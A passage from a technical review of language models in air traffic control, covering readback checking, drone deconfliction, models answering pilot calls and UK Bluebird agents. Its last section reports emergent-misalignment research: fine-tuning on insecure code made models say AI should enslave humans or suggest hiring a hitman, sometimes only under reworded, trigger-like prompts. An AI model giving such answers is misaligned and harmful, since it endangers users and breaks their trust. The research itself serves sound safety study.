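For an instruction with one action, the geometric score depends only on the share of the weight that the model missed, so it ranks any two answers to that instruction in the same order as the weighted average. The difference matters in averages over many instructions. A model that got the altitude wrong in every instruction like the one above would average 0.60 on the weighted measure and 0.01 on the geometric one. A model that got 60% of the instructions completely right and the rest completely wrong would average 0.60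 on both. The geometric score therefore comes closer to measuring how many instructions a model gets completely right.

Controllers' judgements support using the geometric score. Controllers rated 200 model outputs by how well each preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or F1 (0.44).

The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4, the best unadapted model, scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the geometric score, and Chang and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that ordinary measures overstate reliability. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which gives very little credit for partly correct answers, with the amount depending on ε. The team reports that varying ε across four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since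 an ε of 0.001 would raise the altitude example's score from 0.01 to 0.06.

Missed conditions caused much of the shortfall. About half of the actions that scored below 0.1 across the eight unadapted models involved a missed condition. When the team stopped requiring conditions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.54 to 0.71.

Some of the other misses came from differences in labelling. The reference answers split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action and a heading, so a model that labelled the whole phrase as an action lost credit for the heading. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of the 93 instructions with a numeric heading, so software reading its output could often still have recovered the value.

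### Training on the details that matter most

Chang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, on 2,035 labelled instructions that were not in the test. The longer of two training runs took about an hour and a half on one data-centre graphics card.

The shorter run used the ordinary loss, which gives every token the same weight. The longer run used a consequence-weighted loss:

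L = Σ αᵢ(−log pᵢ) / Σ αᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token i, and αᵢ is that token's weight. The team gave the largest weights to altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways, smaller ones to waypoints and taxiways, and the smallest to details such as speeds and frequencies and to filler words.

Suppose an altitude digit has a weight of 2, a word of greeting has a weight of 0.5, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. Each token has an unweighted loss of 0.69. The altitude digit accounts for 80% of their combined weighted loss, so training changes the model mainly to get the altitude right.

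The table compares the two runs with other models and with prompting. A "full prompt" includes both written rules and worked examples. The last column gives the share of instructions in which the model got every action and every detail right.

| Model | Adaptation | Geometric score | Completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.109 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full prompt | 0.489 | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.515 | 40% |
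| Qwen3-8B | Weighted fine-tuning | 0.686 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.057 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted fine-tuning | 0.697 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.541 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 0.487 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Full prompt | 0.707 | 61% |

Qwen3-8B did much better with weighted training than with ordinary training. It labelled 68% of headings correctly, up from 21%. Its F1 score, which ignores the weights, also rose from 0.700 to 0.772, so the model didn't improve on critical details by getting worse at the others. The weighting may not explain all of the improvement, though, because the weighted run went through the training data three times and the ordinary run only twice.

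Both fine-tuned eight-billion-weight models in the table beat unadapted GPT-5.4, but the comparison favours them because they were trained on about two thousand examples of the labelling scheme, while GPT-5.4 had only a description of it. The full prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.707, the best score in the study, and improved Qwen3-8B nearly as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The team did not report a score for GPT-5.4 with the full prompt. As in Mekerishvili's work on extracting commands, the case for fine-tuning is strongest for small models.

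### How well the models judged readbacks

For the readback test, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,853 separate examples. They gave the severity rating a weight of 2, the error type 1.5, the verdict of correct or incorrect 1, and the written explanation 0.5. They multiplied these weights by 2 for extreme errors, 1.5 for critical ones, 1 for high ones and 0.7 for correct readbacks. The severity rating of an extreme error had a weight of 4, compared with 1.4 for that of a correct readback.

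| Model | Adaptation | Right verdict | Right severity | Severity too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.714 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-4B | Weighted fine-tuning | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.720 | 0.382 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-8B | Weighted fine-tuning | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.706 | 0.244 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.080 |
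| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 0.774 | 0.646 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Full prompt | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.057 |

Adaptation raised the accuracy of all three small models' verdicts from barely above 70% to at least 93%. A program that always answered "incorrect" would be right 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 readbacks contain an error.

The improvement in severity ratings is less informative, because the test gives each type of error a fixed severity, shown in the table of readback types. Much of the gain comes from access to these ratings. The fine-tuned models had learned them from thousands of examples, and the full prompt contained them, while the unadapted models had to rate severity from general knowledge.

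Controllers disagreed with parts of that scheme. Half of the 40 controllers rated a missing condition as high, the official answer, but 45% rated it critical or extreme. For a wrong speed or frequency, 45% chose high and 50% chose a more severe rating. A model that called a missing condition critical was marked wrong, even though many controllers would have agreed with it.

Missing conditions were also hard for the models to recognise. Three unadapted models had F1 scores of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.38 on this type of error, and it remained difficult for fine-tuned models.

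### How accuracy and underestimates can rise together

After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B rated severity correctly far more often, but its rate of underestimates also rose, from 0.031 to 0.080. Accuracy can improve while underestimates increase because accuracy also counts overestimates as errors. For example, a program that rated every readback "extreme" would never underestimate severity, but it would be right in only 10% of cases.

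Unadapted Llama behaved somewhat like that program. It was right in 24% of cases and too low in about 3%, so nearly three quarters of its ratings were too high or unusable. Fine-tuning removed most of those mistakes, but also the bias towards high ratings that had kept underestimates rare.

Llama's two figures after fine-tuning, 93.6% and 8.0%, add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same 1,000 cases. They would be consistent if the 8.0% referred only to the 700 readbacks with errors. That would be 56 readbacks, or 5.6% of all cases, and the same conversion would put the rate before fine-tuning at about 2.2%. The rate more than doubled on either basis.

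How much this matters depends on which errors the model underrated. An alerting tool would still warn the controller if the model rated an extreme error as critical, but not if it rated a high-severity error as correct. Chang and colleagues also report how far the ratings fell short, but their measure counts both mistakes as one level. Llama's underestimates averaged about one level, and some were probably errors that it accepted as correct, since it also gave the wrong verdict on 5.6% of readbacks.

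The weighted loss does little to prevent this. It gives severe examples more weight, but the loss on each example still depends only on the probability of the right answer. If the right answer is "critical", moving probability to "high" raises the loss exactly as much as moving it to "extreme". An extra penalty for ratings that are too low would address the problem more directly, but would probably cause more false alarms. Prompting can also reduce underestimates. For GPT-4o-mini, the full prompt cut the underestimation rate from 0.459 to 0.049, although severity accuracy rose only from 0.485 to 0.540.

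### Leaving the large model unchanged

In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided fine-tuning the large model and instead trained a small classifier, with 97 million weights, on 2,456 exchanges from Chinese air traffic control. The classifier proposes a label for each new exchange, and a search program finds similar exchanges with known labels. An unmodified Qwen3-14B receives all of this in its prompt, identifies the intent and the values in the instruction and the readback, and gives the final label.

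On 1,140 test exchanges, the large model and the classifier together were right 91.05% of the time, compared with 87.02% for the classifier alone. Adding the large model helped most with readbacks that contained a wrong value, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. Without the classifier, accuracy fell to 74%.

Deng and colleagues' test included exchanges that weren't readbacks, such as requests for clarification, which Chang and colleagues left out. A tool in real use would receive many of these. The design also lets a provider add new examples without retraining the large model. But the faulty readbacks were again artificial. Deng and colleagues couldn't collect enough genuine errors, so they changed, removed or reworded parts of real, correct readbacks.

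### Constructed errors and real ones

Artificial errors can be easier to detect than real ones. In one of the August study's examples, a controller says "turn left twenty degrees" and the pilot answers "turn nineteen degrees", an unlikely mistake. The fine-tuned models were also trained on errors the team constructed in a similar way, so they may have learned patterns that real pilots' mistakes don't follow.

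In HAAWAII, the project that used Icelandic and British controllers' recordings, Helmke and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on about 103,000 generated exchanges. The model detected 98.1% of errors in other generated exchanges, but only 37 of 87 (43%) in 7.7 hours of recordings from Iceland's operations room. Of its 170 alerts on those recordings, 133 were false.

The two tests differed in several ways. The operational test used automatic transcripts, which got about one in ten of the pilots' words wrong. About half of the real errors were missing readbacks, which the model had not been trained to detect. A program with hand-written rules did better, finding 83% of the errors, but 69% of its alerts were false. The Icelandic results are a good reason to test the newer models on real errors before trusting a score of 94%, though they don't predict how those models would perform.

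Readback errors are also much rarer in real exchanges than in a test where 70% of the readbacks are wrong. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites earlier research that found errors in one in 100 to one in 16 communications. Helmke and colleagues put the figure at about 2% of exchanges. If fine-tuned Llama's accuracy of 94.4% applied equally to correct and incorrect readbacks, then in 1,000 exchanges with 20 errors, it would catch about 19 and raise about 55 false alerts. Roughly three out of four alerts would be false, and controllers would probably start to ignore the alerts.

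A tool with few false alerts could still be valuable. According to research that Helmke and colleagues cite, en-route controllers catch about 90% of readback errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%. To find out whether a tool improves on these rates, researchers would have to measure which additional errors controllers catch with it and whether they start listening less carefully.

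Chang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their balanced test as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to estimate how often errors occur on live radio or whether a model is ready for use. They say none of the models they tested should be used operationally without further validation. They fine-tuned only models with four and eight billion weights, and a test of 1,000 examples is far too small to prove that dangerous failures are rare.

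The first step in that validation would have to be deciding which errors deserve an alert. Helmke and colleagues point out that a pilot who reads back a wrong frequency will often resolve the problem alone, and that a controller may accept a slightly wrong speed. A wrong flight level, or a left turn instead of a right one, may need immediate correction. They can't determine from their recordings which errors should trigger an alert, so they call for simulations in which controllers work with the tool.

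## Language models acting as controllers in simulation

Some researchers have gone beyond checking readbacks and given language models the controller's job, so far only in simulation. Fine-tuning made one model much better at keeping simulated delivery drones apart, but in the hardest of three scenarios nearly half of its drones still failed to complete their flights safely. Other models, which were prompted to act as controllers but not fine-tuned, sounded convincing but often gave the wrong instruction. In Britain, instructors from a college for trainee controllers have graded AI agents on the trainees' exercises, but none of those agents was a language model.

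### How the drone model learned

In their drone study, published in March 2026, Sharifi and colleagues used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, to simulate low-altitude delivery traffic over Frisco, Texas. Between 20 and 30 drones flew four to six routes with two merging points and one intersection. The drones came in two types, modelled on those of Wing and Amazon, and the faster could reach about 45 metres per second.

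A program with hand-written rules flew the drones by choosing one of three actions for each: accelerate, hold speed or decelerate. Its rules depended on how close a drone was to its next waypoint:

- Far from the waypoint with no other drone inside a set safety distance, accelerate if below the desired speed and otherwise hold.
- Far from the waypoint with another drone inside that distance, decelerate if it is ahead and accelerate if it is behind.
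- Near the waypoint, decelerate if another drone is ahead and accelerate if none is.
- Near the waypoint and dangerously close to a drone ahead, accelerate if faster than the other drone and decelerate if slower. If the speeds are equal, choose at random and give the other drone the opposite action.

If an action would have broken a speed limit, the program replaced it with "hold". The simulations produced more than 38,000 examples in under ten minutes, each pairing a situation with its rule-based action.

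Another program then described each situation in English. In one sample prompt, a drone is flying at 12.86 metres per second, below its desired speed. Two other drones are ahead, at distances labelled "very safe". The correct reply is "The recommended action is: Accelerate." The program used fixed thresholds to assign labels such as "very safe", so it did part of the assessment before the model received the prompt.

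The team trained two versions of Qwen-Math-7B, an open-weight model that Alibaba built for mathematical reasoning. It trained one with supervised fine-tuning, which took about six hours, and the other with group-relative policy optimisation, which took about 14 hours. Both runs used LoRA and a single pass through the data.

### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

Group-relative policy optimisation works from each reply's advantage, the difference between its reward and the average for its group. Sharifi and colleagues used groups of four replies. The training program compared the probability p that the updated model gave a reply with the probability p_old before the update, and minimised

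L = −E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)], with ρ = p / p_old

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, for example, the model would gain nothing by making a good reply more than 20% likelier in one update.

Sharifi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for agreeing with the rules. A reply earned 0.5 for naming the same action as the rules and −0.5 for any other, plus a format reward for resembling the reference reply letter by letter. The model therefore learned from the same answers as in supervised training, but less directly. Rewarding it for keeping drones apart in the simulator could have taught it something that the rules did not contain.

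The format reward may also have trained the model towards worse errors, because it scored replies by how closely their text matched the correct reply. If the correct reply is "The recommended action is: Decelerate.", replacing the last word with "Accelerate" changes only two of the 38 characters and gives a similarity of about 0.95, while replacing it with "Hold" gives about 0.76. When all four replies named a wrong action, only the format reward separated them, and it favoured speeding up over holding speed for a drone that needed to slow down. The base model was right 27% of the time, so if its four replies were independent, all four would have been wrong for about 28% of prompts early in training.

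### Accuracy on single decisions

On examples kept out of training, the base model chose the action the rules prescribe in 27% of cases, the supervised model in 88% and the reinforcement-trained model in 53%. Choosing at random among the three actions would be right a third of the time, so the base model must often have given no usable answer or favoured the wrong actions. The team limited replies to ten tokens to save time when serving many drones. If the same limit applied in this test, it would have cut off a model that wrote out its reasoning first, as models trained for mathematics tend to do. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form.

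The study also reports precision and recall, but they add nothing to the accuracy figures. Precision is 75% for all three models, and each model's recall is three quarters of its accuracy (the supervised model's recall is 66%). A scoring program would produce this pattern if it put every wrong answer into a fourth category that was never the right answer.

No model could have reached 100%. One rule makes a drone accelerate when another is close behind, but the prompts describe only drones ahead. Another rule chooses at random.

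The comparison between the two training methods isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning. Sharifi and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times smaller for it than for supervised training, applied it to the base model rather than the supervised one, and had enough memory for only four replies per prompt. Supervised training worked better with this reward and this hardware, but it remains unclear how well reinforcement learning would work with a reward from the simulator.

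### Results when the model flies

In a closed-loop test, each decision changes the situation the model faces next. Sharifi and colleagues ran three new scenarios, each with 25 to 30 drones on five or six routes. A language model controlled ten of the drones and the rules controlled the rest. The table gives averages over ten runs of each scenario. A near-collision is what aviation calls a near mid-air collision, and the success rate is the share of the model's drones that finished without one.

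| Scenario and model | Near-collisions per run | Between two of the model's drones | Between a model's drone and a rule-flown one | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| A, supervised | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| A, reinforcement | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B, base | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| B, supervised | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| B, reinforcement | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.27 |
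| C, base | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| C, supervised | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| C, reinforcement | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.42 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced near-collisions, but every scenario still averaged at least one per run. The reinforcement-trained model had the fewest near-collisions between its own drones in scenario C, but its drones had slightly more near-collisions with rule-flown drones than the base model's did in scenarios B and C. Ten runs per scenario are too few to be sure of such small differences.

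The near-collisions don't account for all the failures. In scenario C, 4.8 of the supervised model's ten drones failed, but they had 0.8 near-collisions with each other and 1.1 with other drones, which could have involved at most 2.7 of the ten. Sharifi and colleagues mention that near-collisions could end a run early, so drones that were still flying at that point may have counted as failures.

### Why 88% accuracy still leaves frequent conflicts

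A drone makes many decisions on each flight. If each were right 88% of the time, independently of the others, only 28% of drones would get ten in a row right. Most single mistakes do no harm, because a drone that speeds up in empty air can slow down at the next step. But mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the situation hardly changes from one step to the next. A model that gets one step wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and a drone that keeps accelerating towards an intersection can run out of time to stop.

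The 88% is also an average over easy and hard situations. A model that was right in 95% of routine situations and 25% of dangerous ones would score 88% if one situation in ten were dangerous. Sharifi and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for situations where drones were close together.

Mistakes can also lead to situations that the training data rarely covered. The rules flew every drone in the training simulations, so the examples mostly show traffic that the rules had kept in reasonable order. After a wrong decision, the model may face an arrangement of drones unlike any in those examples and be more likely to make another mistake. In an extreme case, a model has a probability ε of making its first mistake at each step, and gets everything wrong from then on. Over T steps, it makes on average

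expected mistakes = Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], for t = 1 to T

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, that is about 11 mistakes. A model that recovered fully after each mistake would average 0.5 mistakes. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and a test on separate examples can't show where a given model falls.

The standard remedy in imitation learning is to let the trained model fly, have the expert label the situations it gets into, and retrain it on them. This would be easy in the drone study because the expert is a program that can label any situation instantly.

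The language model also has difficulty coordinating drones. When two drones of equal speed are dangerously close, the rules give them opposite actions. The language model decides for each drone separately, without knowing what it will choose for the other, so it may accelerate both. In scenario A, the model's ten drones formed 45 pairs with each other and at least 150 with rule-controlled drones, yet more than two thirds of the near-collisions were between two of the model's drones. The layout of the routes may explain part of this, since drones that never cross paths can't conflict.

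### Why not run the rules?

The rules that supplied the training answers could have controlled the drones directly. They need almost no computing power, and an engineer can read them. The model takes about 0.2 seconds per drone, so it needs about two seconds for ten drones, and in that time the fastest drone travels 90 metres. Training the model to match the rules gives no reason to expect it to be safer than they are.

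Sharifi and colleagues argue that rule-based methods lack flexibility and scale badly. That is a reasonable criticism of rules in general, but the study doesn't test whether the model does better, and the team leaves that comparison to future work. The test scenarios used the same three drone actions and the same prompt format as in training. A fairer trial would include situations that the rules don't cover, such as an operator's typed request to keep clear of a stadium until a match ends. It would also include a run in which the rules flew all the drones in scenarios A, B and C. Without that run, readers can't tell how many of the supervised model's near-collisions came from crowded routes and how many from the model.

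The better defence of the experiment is that rules can stand in for human experts. They can label 38,000 situations in minutes, so researchers can test whether a language model can learn this kind of task before paying controllers to label anything. The results are encouraging for single decisions but discouraging for whole flights. The model has no demonstrated advantage over the rules for keeping drones apart, and Sharifi and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace established methods.

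Sharifi and colleagues describe systems that give the language model a smaller role. Conventional software works out safe manoeuvres, and the model only filters or ranks them according to what the controller has asked for. If the software is right, a mistake by the model leads to a poor choice among safe options.

### Language models on the radio over San Francisco Bay

The August 2026 study by Ghazanfari and colleagues tested how a language model without any fine-tuning answers pilots' radio calls. The test used a sightseeing flight in a small Cessna from Palo Alto, past San Francisco and Oakland, and back. The transcript has 36 turns, each with a call from the pilot and usually a reply from the controller. The model received the pilot's calls one at a time and answered each as the controller.

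Nine models took part: six open-weight models with about 7 to 47 billion weights, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team varied three things:

- the prompt, from P1, which gave little more than the controller's role, to P5, which set out long lists of rules and responses
- whether the prompt also included the complete transcript of another flight as a worked example
- whether the conversation history that the model saw contained its own earlier replies or those of the real controllers

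That makes 20 combinations. With three runs of each for nine models, the study produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

The main automatic score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's reply and the real one:

ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared series / total words in both replies

A score of 1 means identical wording. The table gives averages for all nine models with the worked example included.

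| Prompt | Model sees its own earlier replies | Model sees the real controllers' replies |
|---|---|---|
| P1, role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| P2, adds local details | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| P3, adds priorities | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| P4, adds strict rules | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| P5, adds scripted responses | 0.159 | 0.224 |

The longest prompt did worst, but most of its disadvantage disappeared when the conversation history contained the real controllers' replies. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that errors accumulated. Once a model had answered "Roger", that reply became part of the conversation and made another "Roger" more likely. In their example, a model gives this answer three times in a row and fails to end radar service and pass the pilot to Hayward tower. With the real history, it hands the pilot over correctly.

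The wording of P5 suggests another cause. It instructs the model to answer "Roger." to fifteen kinds of pilot call, including three consecutive calls to which the real controller responded by warning of a helicopter, clearing the pilot to descend and making the handover. A model that obeyed the prompt would have missed all three actions. The real history evidently helped models depart from the bad instructions, so accumulated error is part of the explanation. But the study gives only weak evidence that long prompts are harmful in themselves, because P4 was also long and did much less harm.

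The worked example raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average. The gain was in style, but a separate rating of overall quality rose by 0.036 points on a five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance.

### Sounding like a controller

ROUGE-L is a poor guide to whether a single reply is safe. When the Cessna was about to land, Gemma 2 told the pilot to "taxi to the run-up via zulu", an instruction for an aircraft on the ground. The reply scored 0.39, above the highest model average (0.31), because it shared the callsign and the words "to" and "the" with the real reply.

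For this reason, Ghazanfari and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. They chose the 25 replies closest to the real controller's from each combination of model and conditions, so the ratings show the models near their best. The table gives the ratings for four of the criteria.

| Model | Callsign | Correctness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.24 | 2.86 | 3.81 | 3.13 |
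| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.35 | 2.68 | 3.60 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.15 | 2.57 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.29 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.14 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.36 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.65 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.44 | 1.70 | 2.47 | 1.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.54 | 1.32 | 2.11 | 1.45 |

Qwen2.5-14B was the best of the nine models at using callsigns but the second worst at giving the right instruction. Such a gap is dangerous on the radio because a pilot may take fluent phraseology as a sign that the speaker knows the traffic.

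One human expert rated 180 of the same replies and generally scored them higher, averaging 3.79 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores while rating, so the two sets aren't independent, and some of the expert's high ratings are unconvincing. In one reply, Gemma 2 invented traffic approaching a runway and gave an altitude limit of 1,500 feet where the real controller had given 1,400. GPT-5.5 rated the reply 1 overall, while the expert gave it full marks on all seven criteria, including the one for not inventing information.

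Some of the low scores reflect information the models didn't have. The real controllers warned of birds on the runways at Hayward and told the pilot to follow a red aircraft into Palo Alto. A model with only the radio transcript could not have known about either. When models were shown the real controllers' replies, which included genuine pressure settings and wind reports, they began to add such details with invented values, and the average score for freedom from invention fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Fine-tuning on more transcripts would probably encourage the same kind of invention unless the model also received live weather and radar data.

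Because the transcript is fixed, it does not show some of the consequences of these mistakes. The recorded pilot reads back a clearance even if the model never issued it, whereas a real pilot would ask what the controller meant or follow the wrong instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of the control loop. They see possible uses in drafting routine calls, running training simulators and screening recordings.

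### Agents that sit a trainee controller's exam

Project Bluebird, in the UK, asks controllers to judge how a model manages several aircraft at once, which neither American study did. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes a partnership, with more than 40 experts, between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air navigation service provider. The partners have built a digital twin, a simulation that reproduces real airspace and traffic closely enough for testing. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the London Area Control Centre version, which includes an interface for controllers to assess AI agents.

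The project has tested two agents in full, and neither is a language model. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for safe and efficient plans. Language models have had a supporting role at most. Sharifi and colleagues cite work in which several Bluebird researchers used them to generate traffic scenarios.

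*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents take an adapted version of the first course at NATS's training college. Human trainees spend five months on the course and control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises, set in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents' developers could freely use digital copies of those exercises but, like trainees, could not see the exam exercises beforehand. In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations in front of an instructor, who writes a report and grades each area of competence on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reviews the reports and decides whether each area is satisfactory, and the agent passes only if all of them are. The table shows which areas the assessor judged satisfactory in each exam.

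| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents failed on safety although the assessors' comments record no loss of separation for either. The college expects a controller to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another whose path it crosses. A controller could clear the climbing aircraft all the way up and plan to turn it in two minutes. If the turn happens on time, they stay safely apart, but a blocked radio or a slow pilot could cause a collision. The college would have the controller stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed. In one assessment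 of Hawk, the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

If safety had been measured by counting near-collisions, as in the drone study, both agents would have received a perfect score despite all these failures.

Developers also learned from the written reports what to fix. In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control missed the levels agreed between Medway and neighbouring sectors. The developers changed Hawk's logic, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. But Hawk apparently faced the same three exercises both times, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

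Processing speed also affected the results. In an interview in *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air navigation trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. A language model that takes seconds to answer could have the same problem.

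### How far the exam can be trusted

To check whether instructors agree with each other, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings, which is reasonable for expert judgement. They were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. A borderline agent could still pass with one instructor and fail with another, which is one reason to have a separate assessor.

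They also checked the simulation by giving it the instructions from real trainees' exercises and comparing the flight paths with those in the college's own simulator. The average error was at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, 92% of aircraft stayed within the instructors' limits, which were half the separation minimum in each direction. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure that their errors neither created nor removed a conflict.

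The exam covers much less than a controller's job. It comes from the first stage of training. It doesn't test radio communication, because the agents send commands directly to the simulator. The twin updates the flight records itself, and the team fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Three half-hour runs are far too short to measure how often an agent would lose separation. A satisfactory grade in every area would show that an agent had learned the basic technique, but a human trainee at that point still has much of the training ahead.

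Any agent that can use the simulator's controls could take the exam, including a fine-tuned language model. Without the radio, the exam would leave out the part of the job that language models seem to do best and would test the decisions that Ghazanfari and colleagues found weakest.

### Checking a plan before acting on it

Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent, is meant to meet the safety standard that Hawk and Falcon missed. Like them, it is rules-based and not a language model. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes, so that it has far fewer manoeuvres to choose from (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

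Mallard first makes an efficient plan for every flight and simulates up to an hour ahead. If two aircraft would come too close, it tries a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both to parallel lanes or sending one down a level. After each attempt it simulates the whole sector again, in case the remedy has caused a conflict with a third aircraft. The simulations include changes in wind, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, during which aircraft continue on their last instructions. The simulation of radio loss is close to the college's definition of ensuring separation. If the search finds no safe plan after up to three rounds of changes, Mallard moves the aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

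The same check could in principle screen a language model's suggestions, since a simulator can test a manoeuvre regardless of what proposed it. The check would be only as good as the simulator's predictions of how aircraft and pilots behave. Mallard has had only early tests on simplified scenarios, and Kent and colleagues have not yet put it through the full exam. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes another agent from the project, trained by reinforcement learning, and likewise does not present it as a language model.

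The digital twin has reached practical use before any of the agents. In January 2026, NATS announced that it was using the twin to assess people applying to become controllers.

The next step for the agents after the exam is live traffic. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described plans for a 2026 trial in which an agent would receive real-time data from the London Area Control Centre and issue instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. The data would flow one way, so the agent could not affect real flights, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. The comparison becomes harder once those decisions differ. If the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the copy departs from the real flight, and the result then depends on how well the twin predicts what the aircraft and its pilot would have done.

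## Unintended changes caused by narrow fine-tuning

Tests of a fine-tuned model usually measure how well it does its new job, such as transcribing calls or choosing manoeuvres. But fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves outside that job. The model can give harmful answers on subjects that were not in the training data, lose earlier abilities, and refuse harmful requests less reliably.

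The model maker's safety tests don't cover these changes, because the maker tested the original weights and fine-tuning produces new ones. A team that fine-tunes the model may also take on legal duties by doing so.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a striking case, first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention.

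The adapted model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as the team expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AI should enslave humans. When another user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

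The team measured this effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time and the original 0%. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control models did not behave like the main model. The team trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure answers as the main model, but the users in its training data had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters more than the code itself.

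*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the third control with GPT-4.1, training it on the same classroom data. The model again gave almost no harmful answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the questions were reworded to mention preparing class materials.

### Why narrow training might have broad effects

One explanation is that the base model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that flawed training data strengthens the bad ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into individual features. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful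 answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

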